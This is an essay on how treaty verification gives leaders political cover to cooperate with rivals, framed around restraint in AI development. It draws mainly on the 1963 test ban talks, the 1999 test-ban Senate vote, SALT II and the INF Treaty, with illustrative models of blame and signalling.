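# Verification as political cover for cooperating with an AI rival

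## Why restraint toward a rival looks naive, and what verification changes

In arms control, rivals agree to limit weapons that both sides could otherwise build. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) counts eight agreements on nuclear forces that Washington signed with Moscow between 1972 and 2010. Proposals to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) development raise a similar problem, because a government that slows its own work may gain little if its rival does not slow down.

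A leader who signs such an agreement takes a personal risk as well as a national one. If the rival complies, the benefits are mostly things that didn't happen, such as a weapons build-up or a crisis. If the rival cheats, the leader's opponents can blame the leader for signing and say the cheating was predictable. Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, predicted that leaders who cooperated with a rival that did not reciprocate would lose power more often than leaders who took a harder line, and tested this on data from 1950 to 1990. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites that work among the evidence that leaders who seem to "over-cooperate" with rivals are punished for it at home. Leaders who favour compromise may therefore wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls to attempt it.

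The public can want a deal and still expect the other side to break it. After the 1980 US election, 90 per cent of respondents in one poll favoured further arms talks with the Soviet Union, according to *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About half of those supporters thought that the United States would keep to an agreement and the Soviets probably would not. American politicians learned to open any discussion of the subject by declaring that they did not trust the Russians, as Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, did in a televised debate. The chapter calls this a "credibility ritual", a way for speakers to show that they are not easily fooled.

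### Verification and its audiences

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, defines verification as the process one country uses to assess whether another is complying with an agreement. The process starts with the treaty's wording, which defines compliance, and continues through monitoring, analysis and evaluation to the handling of a suspected violation. Monitoring is only the evidence-gathering step. A state can do much of it with satellites, radars and other sensors that it operates without entering the rival's territory, known as national technical means. In on-site inspections, inspectors from the other party or an international body visit the places the agreement covers.

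Monitoring can produce a photograph of a missile site, but someone must then judge whether the site breaks the treaty and whether any breach matters. Woolf calls that step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the opening chapter of the 1985 book, people generally agree quite easily on what the evidence shows but have far more trouble agreeing on what it means.

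Checks can give a leader assurance, which is a real reduction in the risk that the rival cheats the country, and political cover, which is protection from blame at home. In a 1976 statement that SIPRI reproduces, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly separated the "symbolic or political value" of inspections from their actual value for verification, which it considered limited.

Who has to be satisfied depends on the country. In the United States, voters can remove a president, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can stop one. Negotiators in the 1970s constantly thought about the objections of one senator, Henry Jackson. Security officials are another audience, because they collect and interpret the evidence. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the president must send the Senate a formal verification assessment with the treaty,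 signed by the Secretary of State, and the intelligence agencies will probably add their own assessment of how well they can monitor it. Officials who dislike a treaty can also brief its opponents, as some did in the 1980s. A third group is endorsers, people or bodies whom sceptics trust and whose approval makes an agreement safer to support. In the Soviet Union, only a few people near the top had to be satisfied, and they had access to the intelligence.

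### How checks answer the charge of naivety

Verification protects a country most plainly by making a rival less likely to cheat successfully. A rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, and having to hide the cheating makes it more expensive and difficult. Early detection also leaves time to react, so American governments have not demanded that a treaty expose every breach. Woolf explains that their usual test has been confidence in catching militarily significant violations soon enough to offset the threat.

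Checks also spare the leader from having to defend the rival's character. Without them, support for the deal rests on an opinion about whether the rival can be trusted, and critics usually have the stronger argument. A leader who can verify compliance can concede everything the critics say about the rival and still defend the agreement, a position Reagan summarized as "trust but verify."

Verification also helps people who endorse an agreement, because it gives them something specific to approve. Paul Nitze, a Reagan administration negotiator known for toughness on verification, testified in 1988 in support of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of US and Soviet missiles. Podvig and Woolf quote his claim of "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without some sign of it reaching Washington.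 Nitze based this claim on the inspection regime, the clarity of the treaty's text and its restrictions on forces and facilities. Other experts could examine all three, whereas if he had vouched for Soviet good faith, they could have judged only his credibility.

The form of the promise also matters. In a reciprocal commitment, each side accepts a limit in return for the other's, which answers the complaint that the leader gave something away for nothing. Critics may still worry that the country will keep honouring its half after the rival has stopped. A conditional commitment addresses that worry because it holds only while a stated condition is met, usually the rival's compliance. SIPRI records that Reagan made such a commitment on several treaties the Senate had not ratified, under which the United States would abide by them for as long as the Soviet Union did.

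A leader who promises restraint only while the rival complies needs reliable monitoring. Without it, the leader cannot know when the promise has lapsed, and critics will suspect that it never will. The right to stop also doesn't make up for any advantage the country lost before it discovered a violation. A conditional promise therefore protects a leader best when violations are detected quickly and the audience believes the leader would respond to them.

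### A small model of blame

A simple formula separates these effects:

Expected blame = chance of cheating × [(chance missed × blame for being fooled) + (chance caught × blame for a caught cheat)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the leader takes 100 units of blame if fooled. Without checks, the rival cheats with probability 0.3 and nothing catches it, so the leader's expected blame is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

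Suppose checks now catch 80 per cent of cheating. A caught cheat still embarrasses the leader, but adds only 20 units of blame because the system worked. If the checks also deter the rival, and the chance of cheating falls to 0.1, expected blame is 0.1 × (20 + 16) = 3.6. Most of that drop comes from detection, which would reduce expected blame to 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 even if the rival kept cheating at the old rate. Deterrence accounts for the rest.

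Critics then persuade the audience that the checks, which haven't changed, would catch only 20 per cent of cheating and that the rival, knowing this, will cheat with probability 0.25. Given these beliefs, expected blame rises to 0.25 × (80 + 4) = 21, and the leader has lost about two-thirds of the cover the checks provided. The country is as safe as before, because the real chance of undetected cheating is still 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, compared with 0.3 without checks.

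The reverse case is worse for the country. Suppose the public believes the good figures but the poor ones are true. The leader still has the political cover of the 3.6 figure, while the chance of undetected cheating is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Assurance depends on how well verification actually detects cheating, while cover depends on how well the public believes it does, so either can exist without the other.

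Arms control illustrates how checks might provide assurance without protecting anyone politically. One proposal for ending the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium in bombs, treated verification as adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production above a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. An increase of that size would do little to alter the military balance, but the amount that could go undetected each year, one per cent of the stockpile, was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. "For an American president, the political problem is the real one," said Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, whom SIPRI quotes. He remarked that a president accused of calling such verification adequate would probably make the front page of the New York Times.

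A treaty that provides political cover without assurance that the rival is complying can make a government careless. The Foreign Service Journal warns that a government that wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat is unlikely to develop other tools against it. A rival that knows it can hide violations also has a new incentive to cheat.

The formula assumes that missed cheating eventually comes to light, which may not happen during the leader's career. It leaves out false alarms, which become more common as monitoring becomes more sensitive. It also treats the blame for a caught cheat as fixed, when it depends on who signed the agreement and what the current leader does next. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a Soviet early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Podvig and Woolf judge its military significance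 questionable, but the Reagan administration pursued the matter forcefully, and the accusation helped it answer opponents of its own missile defence programme. Reagan had not signed the treaty, so catching the violation was if anything an asset to him. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

### Why a hawk's signature persuades

A leader's reputation can also provide political cover. According to an old idea, hawks, who are known for distrusting the rival, can win support for peace more easily than doves, who are known for being ready to compromise with it. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a veteran anti-communist who visited communist China in 1972.

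In this theory, leaders see intelligence and expert advice that voters do not, so voters judge a deal partly by who proposes it. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models voters who are also unsure of the politician's ideology, and whose support depends on both the policy and who proposes it. Under some conditions, the more out of character a party's proposal is, the better its electoral prospects. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) adds a distinction between issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, and issues that depend on values, where they could not. Politicians know which kind of issue they face but voters do not, so only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable.

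Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voters think a proposed deal is as likely to be bad for the country as good. A dove would sign every good deal and 80 per cent of the bad ones. A hawk would sign only 60 per cent of the good deals, but just 5 per cent of the bad ones. If the dove signs, voters should raise their estimate that the deal is good from 50 to about 56 per cent. If the hawk signs, they should raise it to about 92 per cent. The hawk's approval is stronger evidence because the hawk rarely signs a bad deal.

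By the same arithmetic, verification could help a dove. If a dove refuses deals that lack strong checks, the share of bad deals the dove would sign might fall to 20 per cent. If voters can see this, the dove's signature would raise their confidence that a deal is good to about 83 per cent. Insisting on checks therefore partly substitutes for a hawkish reputation, provided that voters believe the checks are strong.

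Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models a longer process in which two states that do not know each other's preferences learn over two periods whether mutual cooperation is possible. In Goldfien's summary of Schultz, hawks have a further incentive to pursue diplomacy, because it moves their party towards the middle, where it may win votes. Goldfien also finds considerable empirical support, some of it experimental, for the hawks' advantage with the public.

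Hawks have an advantage in selling a deal, but they often do not want one. Goldfien also argues that their credibility matters mainly where voters can punish leaders. In an autocracy, the public has little say, and insiders with influence tend to know the foreign situation well enough to judge it themselves, so a dove has room to act. In Goldfien's two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, an elected hawk (Reagan, Menachem Begin) dealt with an autocratic dove (Mikhail Gorbachev, Anwar Sadat). If Goldfien is right, the two sides of a rivalry may need very different amounts of political cover for the same agreement.

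Even the standard example, Nixon's opening to China, is open to dispute. Crean (2017) argues that American opinion on China had already turned, first among the informed public and then more widely, which made the opening "not only possible but profitable". If so, Nixon's reputation explains less than the proverb claims. Cowen concedes in the Marginal Revolution post *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013) that the effect does not always occur.

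### Secret evidence and public belief

Voters can judge a leader's reputation for themselves, but they can rarely judge the evidence on which verification depends. *Politics of verification*, a 1985 article in World Policy Journal, treats this as the central problem. Supporters of arms control liked to say that US satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents had long lists of Soviet violations and terrifying scenarios of future ones. According to the article, both sides exaggerated, but the public had few facts with which to correct them because virtually all the relevant information was secret. Either side could therefore sway opinion with a persuasive story about verification, which in the terms of the blame model means it could change believed detection.

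The article also distinguishes compliance (whether the rival has cheated before) from verification (whether its next violation would be noticed). People tend to confuse the two in public debate. A well-founded list of past violations is bad news about the rival's intentions, but it also shows that someone was able to detect those violations.

Releasing the evidence has limited value because outsiders still have to trust the people who interpret it. In the 1980s US officials showed selected journalists infra-red film that supposedly recorded arms shipments from Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. One journalist could report only "fuzzy white objects", with a voice-over explaining what they were. SIPRI suggests that this trust within a country may matter more to arms control than trust between the two states. Les Aspin, a member of the US House of Representatives, wanted Congress to take part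 in verification so that members of the party out of power could see the process from inside and tell their own side whether anyone was tampering with it.

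## The nuclear test ban talks: how many inspections would be enough

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that a ban on all nuclear tests would include on-site inspections, but could not agree on how many. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three a year. Washington wanted at least seven, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Towards a Test Ban* that March. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed with Britain in August did not ban underground testing.

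In private the gap was narrower. President Kennedy had authorised his chief arms control official to settle for five, according to Burr and Montford's collection of declassified American documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). In April the American and British ambassadors in Moscow offered about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year, according to a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Khrushchev would not go above three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

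### Where the numbers came from

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces radioactive debris and sound waves that instruments can detect from far away. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, so a seismometer may register a tremor without showing whether it was a bomb or an earthquake. Inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious tremor to find out what caused it.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out what a network of monitoring posts could detect. They concluded that 170 posts could pick up atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban began that October.

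New American data soon undermined the Geneva estimate, suggesting that small Soviet earthquakes were more common than the experts had assumed and harder to tell from explosions. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the figures. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes, but their work was so secret that a review didn't find the mistake for several years. In the meantime, Eisenhower's science adviser used the faulty figures to warn that inspectors might have to examine about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests.

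American officials discussed 100 inspections a year in 1959 and settled on about 20 in 1960. They reached 20 by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above an agreed size, which implies roughly 100 such tremors a year. By late 1962 they were asking for eight to ten. A US research programme called Vela had by then found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than previously thought, which gave Washington a scientific reason to lower its demand. But no measurement had shown that a fifth was the right share to inspect.

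If seismology left 100 tremors a year unidentified and five of them were secret tests, 20 inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one test. Seven inspections would have a 31 per cent chance, and three would have a 14 per cent chance. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a test when they reach one. The chances would be higher if there were fewer earthquakes among the tremors, and lower if inspectors could miss the evidence. Harold Brown, then a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection's chance of success "very small".

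It is a political question whether a 31 per cent risk of exposure would deter the Soviet leadership, and whether 14 per cent would do nearly as well. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system if it discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

The Soviet figure had even less to do with earthquakes. Moscow offered three inspections in July 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961 and returned to two or three in December 1962, although the seismic evidence had changed considerably in between. Khrushchev told Kennedy he thought inspection was unnecessary and was conceding it "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". He also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would do. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963)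 replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy added that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress", acknowledging that Congress was one reason.

### Inspectors as spies

Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that Western scientists who favoured inspection were helping to "introduce spies into the USSR". He had some grounds for suspicion. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed society, and the Soviet security service had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also wanted to keep inspectors out because they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

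Each extra inspection therefore helped Kennedy with the Senate and made the treaty harder for Khrushchev to accept. Kennedy also wanted the right to inspect tremors outside the usual earthquake zones, because those would be the most suspicious. He conceded that such a tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, and offered to allow reasonable security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site.

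Sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", seemed to allow evidence to be gathered with fewer foreigners present. Khrushchev proposed three locations on Soviet territory. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the most active earthquake areas, where the stations would have been most useful for ruling earthquakes out. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not believe the boxes alone could distinguish a test from an earthquake.

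### Who decides what is adequate

Every verification system leaves some uncertainty, and a government or legislature's standard of adequacy is how much uncertainty it will accept. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people use arguments about verification to promote the security policy they already want. In this account, governments agree on checks when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think the drawbacks of workable verification are acceptable. Talks fail partly because checks between adversaries create pressure to cheat or spy, and partly because opponents of arms control deliberately make these problems worse.

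Gallagher treats the technical problems as real. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article that applies the lesson to AI, summarises the position as one in which technical evidence limits which judgements are plausible, and political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification*, extends the history into the Clinton years and finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements.

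The thesis is hard to test, because an official who sincerely fears cheating and one who wants to keep testing nuclear weapons can make the same argument. It helps to see whether a critic objects less when there is less uncertainty about verification. The Reagan administration gave some evidence that its objections went beyond verification when it announced that a comprehensive ban was not an American priority even if inspectors could verify it satisfactorily.

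The argument over underground cavities is the clearest example of a real uncertainty being used for political ends. In 1958 Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country could muffle the tremor from a test, which led to the idea of exploding the bomb inside a large enough cavity. Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed, but the theory survived scrutiny, and Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped make the scientific case for a ban, accepted it.

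The practical importance of muffling a test in a cavity remained in dispute. John McCloy, an adviser to the State Department, thought the difficulties of building such a cavity "almost insurmountable", but Brown concluded in late 1959 that muffling was much easier than experts had supposed. According to Brown, Soviet scientists privately accepted the American claims while denying them in public.

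Larger inspection quotas could not fully answer the cavity argument, because inspectors need a detected tremor to investigate. An opponent of a ban could accept every improvement in monitoring and still describe a test that might escape it. According to Daley, opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and what would follow if it failed.

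Teller used the uncertainty to argue for allowing underground tests, at a time when Livermore wanted to develop small nuclear weapons. In 1963 Rusk complained that Teller was not "talking as a technical man when he talked about the test ban". The doubts also affected people who wanted an agreement. After a July 1959 briefing on cavities and the faulty earthquake figures, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests" and began to favour a more limited treaty.

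### How Kennedy got a treaty

The informal testing halt that began in late 1958 showed the political risk of restraint without good monitoring. In April 1961 the director of the CIA told Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small Soviet test. Some military officials accused the Soviets of testing in secret, and Kennedy could not disprove the accusation. When the Soviet Union openly resumed testing that September, American acoustic sensors identified the first explosion almost at once.

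Kennedy made a safer promise in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. American instruments could detect Soviet atmospheric tests from outside Soviet territory, so if the Soviet Union resumed them, the United States would know quickly and could do the same. The pledge also restricted the American weapons programme relatively little, since underground testing could continue.

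Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". On 2 July he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Arms Control Association notes that this would avoid the question of inspections. The United States had suggested such a ban several times since 1959, so Kennedy's pledge alone cannot explain why Khrushchev now agreed. The Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders keener on an agreement, and the American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was developing its own bomb.

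The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The treaty did not cover underground tests, so they could verify it by national technical means, without on-site inspections. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had pointed out a year earlier that such a treaty would let the United States continue underground testing without worrying about Soviet cheating. Kennedy's negotiators also obtained a right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered the country's supreme interests, which the White House considered necessary for Senate support.

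Kennedy still needed endorsers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" could maintain American superiority. Their opposition at Senate hearings would probably have killed the treaty. They agreed to support it in return for four safeguards:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
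- readiness to resume atmospheric testing
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities

Only the last safeguard would help detect cheating. The others assured sceptics that the United States would keep developing weapons and could respond if the treaty collapsed. Maintaining the ability to resume atmospheric tests, one of these safeguards, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

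On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The military's endorsement, broad public approval and Kennedy's efforts to win over Republicans all helped. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 opinion surveys with government decisions on arms control and found that support of 60 to 69 per cent could influence policy even against powerful bureaucratic interests. Support above 70 per cent also deterred political opponents.

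The treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere and the fallout they caused. It did much less to restrain the arms race, because underground testing became routine. Kennedy found political cover by banning the tests the United States could already monitor and leaving out underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspections.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Starting in 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government specialists, spent two decades developing and testing ways for countries to share seismic evidence. Negotiators built many of its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspections and 321 monitoring stations. Testing these methods together gave governments a common technical basis before they reached political agreement, but the US Senate still had to decide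 how much doubt it would accept.

The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Approval required 67 votes. The majority leader, Trent Lott, said afterwards that thoughtful senators had found the treaty "not verifiable" and "fundamentally flawed", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Critics pointed to reports that the CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting very small tests at its Arctic site. President Clinton acknowledged that such tests were hard to detect but argued that the treaty would give the United States new tools for finding them.

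Monitoring had improved much since the Geneva talks. In 2003, Burr and Montford wrote that tests of one kiloton or more could be detected with "high probability" in any environment. In 1960, the United States had proposed banning underground tests only above about 20 kilotons, because it thought it could monitor those adequately. Later instruments could have been used to verify a far lower limit, but the new treaty banned tests of any size, so some forbidden tests would always be too small to detect reliably.

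The two sides disagreed about whether those tests mattered. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified that they would not be militarily significant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, opponents thought secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2025) quotes that warning in restating the opponents' argument. In 1999, however, Robinson and the two other laboratory directors also said they could support the treaty with six safeguards and full funding for maintaining weapons without tests.

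Maintaining the weapons was the other main issue at the hearings, and better monitoring could not resolve it. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, argued that confidence in American warheads would decline without testing, and he objected to a permanent ban. The seismologist Lynn Sykes wrote in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (2000) that concerns about verifiability and the reliability of weapons are "proxies" for larger disagreements about national security.

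Party conflict explains much of the result. Forty-four of the 45 Democrats voted for the treaty and the other voted "present", while 50 of the 54 Republicans voted against it. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to hold hearings because he wanted the administration to submit two unrelated agreements first. Clinton's impeachment had worsened relations between the parties. When Democrats pressed for action, Lott offered a vote that was only 12 days away.

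By then opponents had enough votes to defeat the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Senator Jon Kyl, who led the lobbying against it, said that by 14 September, three weeks before the hearings, 34 senators had decided to vote no. Testimony about seismology at the hearings could not have caused those decisions. But Kyl and Schlesinger had been making their case to Republicans in private since August, so arguments about the treaty may still have influenced the senators.

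Some Republicans were uneasy with the process. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to delay the vote, and at least 17 of them must have been from outside the Democratic Party. Even if every signatory had later supported the treaty, it would have fallen five votes short. Party conflict probably made the defeat quicker and the margin wider, but even in a calmer debate, supporters would have had to persuade several more senators.

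Clinton's endorsers included former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs and 32 Nobel laureates in physics, but Republican sceptics had their own. Richard Lugar, a senator known for supporting international agreements, opposed the treaty, which gave other Republicans political cover for voting no. A commentary in the Congressional Record, published by GovInfo, argued that his opposition meant Republicans "can safely do what is right without fear of serious domestic political repercussion". Supporters of the treaty cited overwhelming public approval, which by Graham's findings should have deterred opponents. Graham also found that the public knew very little about the details of arms control, and senators may have expected few voters to punish them over a treaty the public had barely followed.

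Better instruments had widened the range of bans a president could plausibly defend, but they had not produced a standard that both parties accepted. Many senators who rejected the treaty still wanted the United States to continue its voluntary halt to testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). That policy gave Washington no right to inspect other countries, but it left the United States free to resume testing whenever it chose. This suggests that some opponents objected more to a permanent obligation than to the quality of the checks.

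The dispute over very small tests continues. In 2026 the United States accused China of secret nuclear tests. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* explains that governments can call some activities "experiments" rather than tests, so arguments about definitions become arguments about intent.

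## SALT II and the INF Treaty: verification claims by Carter and by Reagan

In June 1979, twenty years before the Senate rejected the test ban, President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, or SALT II. It limited the number of long-range missile launchers each side could have and allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. It provided for no on-site inspections, so the United States would rely on satellites and its other national technical means to verify compliance. Carter struggled to win the Senate's approval, and the treaty never reached a vote.

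In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, under which inspectors visited missile bases and factories. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. On-site inspection may help explain why it fared better than Carter's SALT II, but Reagan also had a different reputation, a more favourable bargain and a friendlier Soviet leader.

### Carter's "adequate" verification

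Carter told Congress in January 1979 that SALT II would "not rely on trust", because satellites and other proven means could show whether the Soviet Union was complying, according to NZPA-Reuter's *President tells sceptical Congress pact will work*. His administration called such verification "adequate". Officials conceded in a 1978 report that some cheating might go undetected, but said the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation big enough to alter the nuclear balance. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* described the report as an attempt to calm critics, who feared that Carter wanted a treaty badly enough to accept unwarranted risks.

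Satellites could count missile silos but could not see inside a missile. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, later explained why this mattered in a memo in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*. SALT II kept the previous treaty's counting rules, he wrote, but added limits on features such as the number of warheads on a missile and changes in the weight it could carry. To check those limits, the United States needed telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test flight. Opponents used this difficulty to argue against the treaty. In the American Security Council's *The United States and SALT (1979)*, an excerpt from a campaign film, a speaker said that a photograph could no more reveal a cruise missile's range than a picture of a parked car could show how far the car would go.

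The United States then lost two listening posts in Iran, which had monitored Soviet missile tests, because of the revolution there. Harold Brown, by then Carter's defence secretary, said on 17 April 1979 that the United States would need about a year to regain its ability "to verify adequately", according to The New York Times. He argued that the gap would not be decisive, because the Soviets would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty. But the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had estimated that fully replacing the posts could take up to five years, and the estimate leaked. NZPA-Reuter's *Doubt over S.A.L.T* reported that Jake Garn, a Republican senator, charged that nothing could make up for the loss before 1984.

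Brown was estimating how soon the country could detect any large-scale cheating, while the CIA was estimating how soon it could see everything it had seen before, so both could have been right. But a voter who heard "one year" from the administration and "five years" from its own intelligence service had good reason to doubt the administration.

John Glenn, a Democratic senator and former astronaut, had studied verification closely. He broadly supported the treaty, but said he would oppose it unless he was sure the United States could monitor Soviet compliance, and he told Carter that the loss of the monitoring posts in Iran worried him most. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported a count by the Senate's Democratic whip of 50 senators for the treaty or leaning for it, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided. Carter would therefore have needed 17 of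 the 20 undecided senators to reach the two-thirds needed for ratification, and many of them would probably listen to Glenn.

Congressman Les Aspin, an expert on Carter's side who wanted Congress to take part in verification, argued in Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* that American instruments could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. Worries about verification began to fade. According to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, the Senate Intelligence Committee produced a secret report that one observer thought either side could use. Glenn read it without reaching a conclusion and considered attaching three reservations to the treaty.

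### What stopped SALT II

In a speech before the signing of SALT II, Carter predicted that the debate would turn on four questions, one of which was whether the United States could verify Soviet compliance. The others were why the country needed the treaty, how it fitted American defence strategy, and what it meant for Soviet behaviour elsewhere. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, 19 senators set out serious concerns in a letter. Carter, eight of whose own party were among them, replied in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter*. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, supported the treaty despite many letters and petitions against it from his constituents in West Virginia.

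The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay consideration of the treaty, though nothing about American monitoring had changed that week. The White House (1980) statement said he still believed ratification was in the national interest, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time".

The treaty may already have been failing when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says that the invasion "further eroded" the chances of ratification, and people in Washington disagreed at the time about whether the treaty was already moribund. Carter had faced months of argument over verification, which left an important Democrat undecided. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so nobody can say whether verification would have defeated it.

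The judgement that SALT II was hard to verify did not last. The Reagan administration was known for attacking the treaty, but in August 1987 its national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, said that SALT II had been "relatively easy to verify" by national technical means, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). He was comparing it with treaties on mobile missiles, which are easier to hide.

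### "Trust but verify"

Reagan's presidential campaigns of 1976 and 1980 drew on conservative suspicion of arms control. Granieri says in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan attacked SALT II from both left and right, because it limited the growth of arsenals instead of reducing them and because he was convinced the Soviets cheated.

The INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that threatened western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. Arms control experts in both parties saw the proposal as a delusion or as a clever way to avoid negotiating. The Soviets walked out of the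 talks in 1983, when the American missiles arrived, and returned in 1985, the year Gorbachev came to power.

Reagan's slogan for the INF Treaty was a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*, or "trust, but verify". Most accounts say he learned it from Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia who advised him informally. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* recounts that when he recited it at the signing ceremony on 8 December 1987, Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting," and the room laughed.

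Like Carter, Reagan promised Americans that they would not have to take Soviet compliance on faith. Reagan could add that American inspectors would be living beside a Soviet missile factory.

### A demand that Moscow accepted

In March 1987 the United States proposed what was probably the most sweeping verification plan in the history of arms negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 sites on the other's territory. Inspectors could also visit any suspect facility at short notice, and the host could not refuse. An official acknowledged that the Soviets could in principle demand to see the CIA's headquarters, but said the United States would then ask to see the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

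Few American officials expected Moscow to accept the whole inspection package. Soviet governments before Gorbachev had consistently rejected such demands, and some American officials doubted that inspection was a sensible goal. A CIA (1985) note asked why anyone would want a treaty with a hostile and secretive country if the treaty's limits were so detailed that only on-site inspection could verify them. Weinberger wrote that if the two countries trusted each other enough for effective inspection, they probably wouldn't need a treaty.

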